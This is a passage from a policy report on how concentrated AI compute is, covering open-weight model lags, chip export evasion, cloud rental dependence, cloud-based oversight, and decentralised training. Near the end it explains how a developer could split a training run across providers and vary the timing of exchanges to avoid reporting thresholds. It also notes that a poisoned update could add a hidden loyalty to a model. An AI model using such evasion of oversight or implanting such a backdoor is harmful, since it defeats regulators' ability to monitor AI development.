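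| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is one of the five hyperscalers. Owning a lot of compute evidently does not guarantee a leading model, although Amazon rents out much of its capacity and may have had other priorities.

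Epoch AI uses a different index but gets similar results. It found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in its next measurement, which covered January to May 2026. The four-month gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are, because developers can train their models on public test questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own work, even though Kimi scored higher in their tests.

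Companies also have their models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had the model behind Fable about 114 days before its release. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay and Kimi K3.1 Pro had none, the real gap between them would be nearly six months instead of 64 days. This delay matters most if the danger is a company using its best systems in secret.

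### Using someone else's compute

The Chinese results would be stronger evidence against the importance of compute if Chinese developers had relied only on chips they could legally buy. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

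More evidence appeared in November, when Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers typically hold eight chips each, so this deal alone would have given Moonshot about 256 chips, a tiny fleet by the standards of Anthropic or OpenAI. Moonshot cancelled a larger deal, worth $150 million, for access to advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the United States announced limits on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

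Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it can't use any overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Just before its replacement came out, Moonshot's best model would be about eight months behind with releases every six months, or about 14 months behind with yearly releases. Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot plans to make its next model significantly larger than Kimi K3, so it may need even more compute.

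Distillation is another way to benefit from someone else's compute. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save it much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer has already done. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. The practice goes well beyond one company. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

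Nobody has publicly measured how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Moonshot must have done more than copy, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. But distillation can make a developer look more efficient than it is. Mertens and colleagues, for example, counted only the compute used to train each model itself, so if a developer had learned from a stronger "teacher" model, their method would attribute the benefit to the developer's own skill.

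Distillation also depends on the leader selling access to its model. American developers have begun working together to prevent distillation, and competitors could not distil a model that a company kept entirely to itself. The method would therefore be much less useful against a small group planning to seize power with a secret model than against an ordinary business that sells access.

### Talent, data, money and distribution

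Besides compute, talent can put one company ahead of another, because skilled researchers can get much more out of the same chips. Mertens and colleagues found that within a single company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others, although those models may have had different purposes. Meta had an estimated million H100e for its AI lab at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI described it in May 2026 as still trying to catch up. Meta had tried to attract top researchers with enormous pay and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute" for its lab. Talent is easier to spread than chips, because researchers can change employers and take their knowledge with them, but many of the best want to work where compute is plentiful.

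User data can give an advantage that is harder to copy. A company with millions of users can see which answers they accept and which tasks its model fails to finish, while someone who publishes a model's weights may never learn how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback may be the first technical area where closed developers can clearly dominate.

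To collect that feedback, a company needs distribution, meaning a way to reach many customers. Good distribution can even make up for a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but many users had a better experience with Claude because Anthropic had built better software around it. Large technology companies can also sell AI through their existing products, as AI Now pointed out, and customers may stay even if a competitor's model is just as good.

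Money can buy most of these things, including compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity. But money works only if someone is able and allowed to sell. By May, the rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and a change in American rules had forced Moonshot to abandon its Indonesian deal after agreeing a price. Governments can control compute more easily than the other sources of power, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and that someone has to house and power, while it can be hard to stop an idea or a researcher from crossing a border.

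### Why running AI keeps compute scarce

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. Suppose a company with a million H100e and a university with 1,000 both use the same open-weight model. The company can run about 1,000 times as many AI workers. If someone finds a way to run the model on half as many chips, both can run twice as many workers, but the company still has about 1,000 times as many as the university. The company could use its workers to write software, look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems, or argue its case to every official in a country at once.

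The best open-weight models are also fairly expensive to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, and cost an average of $2.11 per task. Even Moonshot, which has the weights of all its models, went looking for more chips to run them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company mainly wanted capacity for inference, though it also asked about training.

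Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. The two figures are hard to compare, but if both are right, demand will outgrow supply by a factor of about three in a year. Prices would then have to rise, or many people would have to use less AI than they wanted. Cheaper methods might not end the shortage, because people find more uses for AI workers as they become cheaper.

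More AI workers do not always bring proportionately more power. A thousand AI lawyers may be little better than ten at winning one case, but they can handle far more cases. Fogelson and colleagues do not settle how much an owner gains by using extra compute to do more tasks, but they expect the gain to vary widely between fields.

AI research may be the field where the answer matters most, because AI workers could discover methods that make every chip more productive. If those methods worked equally well at any scale, a small owner could use them to make up for a lack of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simple equation to illustrate the opposite extreme:

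capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 4, capability is 4 × 4, or 16. Raising *A* to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 8 raises capability to 64. If this formula holds, even a highly skilled team of AI researchers would need more chips before it could benefit from its discoveries.

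## Does renting compute give an organisation independent power?

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, and Anthropic competes with Google while running some of its models on Google's machines. Governments might therefore spread AI power by ensuring that anyone can rent compute, whoever owns it. However, the owners would still control the machines, and their interests may come to differ from the renters'.

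### Owned, reserved and on-demand compute

An organisation can buy chips and either house them itself or pay someone else to house them. It can reserve a fixed amount of a provider's capacity, often for several years, and it usually has to pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. Or it can rent whatever capacity a provider has available, typically by the hour.

| | Owned hardware | Long-term reservation | On-demand rental |
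|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | The owner, or whoever runs the building | The provider, within the limits of the contract | The provider, often at short notice |
| Who sees the workload? | The owner, and to some extent any outside operator | The provider sees who the customer is and how much it uses, and may see more | The same |
| Who sets the price? | The chip seller, once | Both sides, until the contract ends | The provider, who can change it |
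| Who gets priority in a shortage? | The owner | The tenant, up to the amount reserved | Customers with reservations |
| Whose law applies? | The law of the place where the machines stand | That law, and the law of the provider's home country | The same |

Even an organisation that owns its compute needs electricity, replacement chips and software updates, and a government can stop foreign companies from supplying the last two. Renting without a reservation gives the least security. Amazon, for example, sells spare capacity at a discount but can take the machines back with two minutes' warning. That may suit a student running an experiment, but a company serving millions of people needs a reservation.

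### What a reservation protects

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Three months at that rate would cost about $9.3 billion, well above the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

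The agreements extend into 2029, but Anthropic can't count on having the chips until then. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. That period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could lose some of the capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". He also said SpaceX might renew the deal at a higher price.

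SpaceX would lose a lot of money if its tenants left. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026). SpaceX had already told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce. If so, SpaceX has more bargaining power than its tenants while the shortage lasts. If there were plenty of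 chips for rent elsewhere, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a lower price.

Renting can also give the use of chips to an organisation better able to use them. SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, partly because the chips didn't match, before it rented the whole site to Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg account described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

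Long reservations protect a tenant from rising prices, but they add the risk of owing money for compute it no longer needs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers and will owe much of it even if demand falls. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice. A developer with bills like these would find it expensive to withdraw a popular model or slow its work, even if it thought safety required doing so.

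A compute provider's legal problems can also affect its customers. In July 2026, a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre because SpaceX lacked the necessary permits. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* noted that this could endanger part of the Anthropic contract, although Anthropic had no control over the turbines.

### Landlords that are also rivals and investors

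Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. They could also use what they learn about its business to compete with it, Forlini reports. Even without reading a tenant's data, a cloud company knows how many chips the tenant has ordered and where, and a sudden increase might reveal that a large training run is about to begin.

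Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips so that it depends less on any one supplier. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks this variety gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab would have. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for at least $389.9 billion (about 82%) of Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud commitments. If Anthropic fell out with one of them, it would probably have to ask the other three for most of the replacement capacity.

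Some of these companies have a large stake in Anthropic's success. Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 onwards, and by April 2026 its holding was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would therefore lose a customer and part of its investment.

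Their shares give these compute providers little formal say in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of stock that generally has no votes. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of the directors. But investors can also influence a company through the terms of their funding. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If it does, Anthropic would have another reason to keep selling as much AI as it can.

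OpenAI has gradually loosened its ties to Microsoft, which was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and then kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services and Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. OpenAI can now rent compute from any provider, but Microsoft can also sell OpenAI's models. Epoch AI reports that, since another renegotiation in April 2026, Microsoft has kept all the revenue from the OpenAI models it runs for its own customers.

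### From renting to leasing

Both developers took steps in 2026 to control more of their own hardware. In June, OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom to run language models. It plans to deploy the chip at gigawatt scale "with data center partners". Its own design could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it will still need a manufacturer for the chip and data centres with the power to run it.

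The Anthropic Direct programme gives Anthropic data centres outside the big clouds. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay other companies $125.2 billion over five years to lease the compute, and that those companies will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic has bought very little outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

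Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of promissory notes from Anthropic in place of rent on chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The arrangement gives Anthropic a supplier that doesn't sell a rival to Claude, but it also makes that supplier a very large creditor.

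### When providers have withdrawn service

Amazon suspended the social network Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence and that Parler could not moderate such material effectively. Parler had about a day's warning. It sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that Parler was unlikely to prove a breach of contract. Parler returned with a new host about five weeks later. A social network can survive that long offline with some loss of users, but an AI developer's customers might have moved to a competitor by then.

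Microsoft acted against a much more powerful customer in 2025. In August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft could refuse to take part in the surveillance, but it could not prevent a customer from continuing it with another provider.

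Providers also cut off customers in response to government action. In July 2025, the American company Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned Nayara. India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

In 2026, the US Department of War decided to stop using Claude after falling out with Anthropic over its military use. In June, about three months after declaring Anthropic unwelcome, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Up to a third of the work may therefore still have depended on Anthropic. The department said it would no longer rely on a single AI provider. The government also had power over Anthropic, which sent senior technical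 staff to Washington that month to argue against an export control.

Parler, Unit 8200 and Nayara were not frontier developers, and providers would presumably be slower to cut off a customer that pays them billions of dollars a month. But the Parler and Nayara cases show that a provider can cut off a customer well before a court has ruled on the dispute.

### Sovereign compute

Many governments want "sovereign" compute so that they depend less on foreign companies and states. A data centre with that label may stand on a country's own soil but still run on American chips, use American software and have an American operator. Epoch AI estimates that sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies, rather than states, appear to own most of them. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre announced in 2025. It will use Nvidia's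 chips, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

Hosting the machines on its own soil gives a country some protection, because its police can enter the building and its courts can order the operator to keep the service running. But an American operator must also obey American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. In June 2025, a French senator asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee under oath that the company would never hand over French citizens' data without the French authorities' consent. The executive said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

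A domestic operator would remove that problem but still need foreign chips. If the United States banned further sales, the existing chips would keep working, whereas a provider can close a cloud account in minutes. The country would have time to look for other suppliers, but it would fall further behind every year it failed to find one. Owning and operating chips therefore gives a state much more protection in a sudden dispute than in a long one.

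### The landlord as overseer

A cloud provider's power over its customers may be an advantage for safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, suggests that cloud providers could help governments by securing AI systems, keeping records, checking what customers do and enforcing rules. A provider would first confirm a customer's identity, as banks do. It would then watch for unusually large computing jobs, report them to a regulator, and stop the service if the customer broke the law. The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024, but a year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's requirement to report training runs.

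Large training runs are hard to hide from the company that owns the chips. Suppose the law required providers to report any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold from the same executive order. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a customer would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days to reach it. A provider would notice an order of that size, and the steady, heavy traffic between the chips would suggest training.

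A dangerous use that needs few chips is much harder to spot. A criminal group running an open-weight model on 100 chips to break into hospitals might look like any other small business. Providers could inspect what customers are running, but that would expose trade secrets and private data, and many customers encrypt as much as they can. Microsoft said it investigated Unit 8200 without looking at the customer's content, and it began only after journalists published their findings. Customers can also hide behind a front company or split a job between several providers, so that each provider sees only part of it.

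Cloud oversight would miss some of the largest developers. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI mainly use chips that their parent companies own, so no independent cloud provider could report them or cut off their access. Together they had about half of the compute that the five American frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. A rule that applied only to cloud customers would have OpenAI and Anthropic supervised by their competitors, while those competitors supervised themselves, so regulators would need to inspect the chip owners directly.

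More basically, critics of concentrated power object that a compute provider able to stop any dangerous customer can also stop a harmless one. It might favour its own AI lab, give in to a hostile government, or drop a customer whose politics embarrass it. But a provider that earns billions from a customer may not want to look closely at what that customer is doing.

The law could reduce both problems by having a regulator or court decide whether to cut off a customer and the provider carry out the order. In an emergency the provider could act first, but it would have to give its reasons and restore the service if a court disagreed. This would make arbitrary shutdowns rarer in a country with independent courts. It would help little if the government were trying to seize power, because the government could easily use a few large providers to cut off everyone else.

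Renting spreads the use of compute much further than control over it. Organisations that rent can build leading models, win customers from their providers and criticise them publicly, so renting supports competition and outside scrutiny. It offers much less protection against a provider that is willing to break the law, because the provider could cut off access to its chips immediately and dispute the damages later. Anthropic might survive losing one of its four main providers, but a university that rents all its compute from a single provider might have to stop work. Anthropic's four main providers are all American companies, and Anthropic would lose most of its compute if the US government ordered them to cut it off.

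## Can scattered computers train a leading model together?

Universities, small companies and individuals already own many AI chips. If they could train a model together on those chips, they would not need a large cloud company's permission. The largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so a network that combined a small part of the rest could in principle match it. Several start-ups have trained models this way, but the best-documented of their large models is only about as good as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023.

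### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train one model on many chips is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve its predictions. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Chips may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. None can move on until the slowest has finished.

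A gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. The links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, but a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. At that speed, each update to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

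### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, greatly reduced this traffic by letting each participant work alone for long periods. Their method has five steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each trains its copy alone for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).
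3. Each subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the participants average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the original weights.
5. Everyone downloads the result and starts again.

The outer optimiser receives the average of (θ − θᵢ), where θ is the shared weights and θᵢ is participant *i*'s weights after *H* steps. Subtracting that average from θ would give the mean of the participants' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which also moves the weights some way in the direction of earlier rounds' updates.

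Suppose a model has a billion weights of 32 bits each and trains for 64,000 steps. Uploading one update at 60 megabits per second takes about nine minutes. If participants exchanged updates at every step, each would spend about 395 days uploading. Exchanging updates every 500 steps (*H* = 500) would reduce this to 128 uploads, which take 19 hours.

In the main experiment, eight participants trained a model with 150 million weights. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

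Later results were less favourable. Using data from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

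### One company's sites or many owners' machines

The same methods can help a company that can't get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, but it expects developers to build larger single sites first.

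When one company trains a model across several sites, that company stays in charge. Kryś and colleagues expect this kind of training to strengthen the leading companies, because they could keep growing even when local power grids could not supply them. Control spreads only with decentralised training, in which the machines belong to different owners. Even then, large companies can adopt any useful method that smaller ones publish.

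### What pooled runs have achieved

The table lists the main pooled runs that trained a language model from scratch.

| Model | Organiser | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
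| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | Pluralis Research | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The operation counts for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-13B are estimates that assume six operations per weight for each token. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the 13-billion-weight run as a test of new software, which explains why it was so short. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos, another start-up, announced a pooled run with 100 billion weights. That would be a record for size, but the number of weights alone doesn't show how much training a model has had or how good it is.

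In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still training at the time, ended up using a similar amount to those pooled runs. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which has the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, could complete Covenant-72B's training in a little over an hour.

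Covenant-72B was a large improvement on earlier models trained on pooled computers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience scored 24.2%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but did better than Covenant-72B on several tests of common sense. The models learned from different data, so these scores can't show exactly how much pooling reduces quality. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

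Pooling may be more useful for improving a model that already exists. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help train INTELLECT-2, an open model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. Most of the compute went into generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. However, in later tests INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether pooling was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

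### Checking the investors' claims

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis's own account of training its model, reports 330 contributor machines. Jake Brukhman, who runs CoinFund, which invests in companies that build decentralised AI networks, gave a higher figure in Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He wrote that Pluralis had trained the model in June on thousands of GPUs, entirely outside a corporate data centre. He may have been thinking of a 2025 run, for which Pluralis reported more than 1,700 GPUs.

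Pluralis also kept 44 of its own machines in the 2026 run after opening it to the public, and put the first and last parts of the model on cloud servers. Five days into the run, its machines supplied 92% of the compute, according to Pluralis's public dashboard. That share probably fell as more people joined.

Brukhman also cites Epoch AI's research as evidence that pooled training is catching up. Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had more than a year earlier, so growth may already be slowing.

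Epoch AI doubts that organisers can find enough scattered chips to train a leading model. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a frontier training run, but its owners bought it because they expected to make money. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will probably not catch up with the frontier this decade.

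### Slow links, small machines and bad updates

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. INTELLECT-1's participants had needed more than eight minutes per exchange for a much smaller model. Slow connections still exclude many people. Pluralis set a minimum of 200 megabits per second, over three times the typical home upload speed.

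Memory is another obstacle. Alexander Long of Pluralis told Fortune (2025) that most methods require every participant to hold the whole model, so small machines limit its size. Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few hobbyists could afford.

Pluralis instead divided its model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine only one, so machines had to pass on intermediate results for every piece of text. For Pluralis-8B, each set of results would have been 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that about a hundredth as many numbers could carry the same information, reducing the time to about 0.03 seconds. Larger models make this easier, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, leaving more time to send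 each message. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre.

Contributors joined that run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging the weights. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) simulated a different method and found a similar trade-off. Waiting for 86% of updates gave almost the same quality as using all of them, but accepting only the first 22% made the model clearly worse.

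Some participants may also cheat, for example by copying someone else's update to collect a reward. Covenant-72B's software checked whether each update improved the model's predictions on a sample of text. Participants lost points if their update helped more with random text than with the text they were assigned. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that nobody could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the software used about 17. These checks can catch an update that makes the model worse, but they could miss one that adds a hidden loyalty without affecting the model's predictions on ordinary text.

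### Who pays, and who controls the model?

An open-weight model costs a lot to train and almost nothing to copy, so contributors can't easily earn their money back by selling it. Brukhman says pooled training has already proved cheaper than using a data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, found no clear measurements of how costs change as pooled runs grow and spread over more places.

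Covenant AI rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. In April 2026, a month after publishing its results, it left the network and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of secretly keeping control of it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Unchained reported that Covenant's founder also alleged that Steeves had cut off the team's income. If the allegations are true, one person could put financial pressure on a project that more than 70 participants had helped to build.

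Covenant AI published its model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the network. Pluralis wants contributors to own a model together and earn money from it, so it gives each of them only one part. Avraham and colleagues say that no party ever has all the weights. But Pluralis had machines at every stage of the 2026 run and stored copies of their weights, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. It also decided who could join and could remove a participant by refusing to renew their credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not fully decentralised.

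A model that nobody can download would also be a weaker check on power than an open-weight one, because outsiders would depend on the network much as they now depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What pooled training does to oversight

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on governments being able to find the large data centres where companies train leading models. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training could weaken this approach by making it easier to split a training run among cloud providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each.

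Suppose a developer wants the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation training run, the threshold in the American order that President Trump revoked. If dividing the run among eight providers raised the compute needed by half, each provider would see about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Providers could look for regular exchanges of data between sites, but to do so they would have to share information about their customers. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to make the exchanges harder to spot.

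A fully decentralised network would also be hard to shut down, since other machines could replace any that the authorities seized. Nobody had built such a network for AI training when Kryś and colleagues published their analysis in mid-2025. The largest runs since then still had obvious weak points. A court could have ordered Pluralis to stop admitting machines. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that could have closed their accounts.

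Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that decentralised training might also reduce harmful concentrations of power, but take no position on whether it would do more good than harm. They expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead either way. For now, pooled training adds little to what people can already do with open-weight models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable than Covenant-72B. Pooled training would matter more for both oversight and independence if companies such as Moonshot stopped releasing their weights.

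## How widely must compute be spread to restrain the strongest actor?

Suppose one company holds 40 of the world's 100 units of compute. The other 60 could belong to three rivals with 20 units each, or to 6,000 small owners with a hundredth of a unit each. The leader would face very different opposition in these two cases, even though people might call compute "distributed" in both.

### Three rivals or 6,000 small owners

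The leader may have more freedom in the market with small owners than in the one with three rivals, even though the first is much less concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, scoring about 1,600 against 2,800. Two of the three rivals could together match the leader's 40 units, while 4,000 small owners would have to act together to do the same.

If the 100 units stand for the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, each rival has 3.2 million and each small owner has 1,600. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100e, a rival could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 22 hours, while a small owner would need about five years. Small owners could pool their machines, but such networks have so far produced only modest models.

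*Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019) studies a similar problem in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where anyone with most of the computing power can take control of the shared record of payments. It uses a voting model from *Values of Large Games II*, in which a few big players face an "ocean" of tiny, unorganised ones. In the model, all the players join a coalition one by one in random order, and a player's power is the chance that its arrival takes the coalition to 50% of the total.

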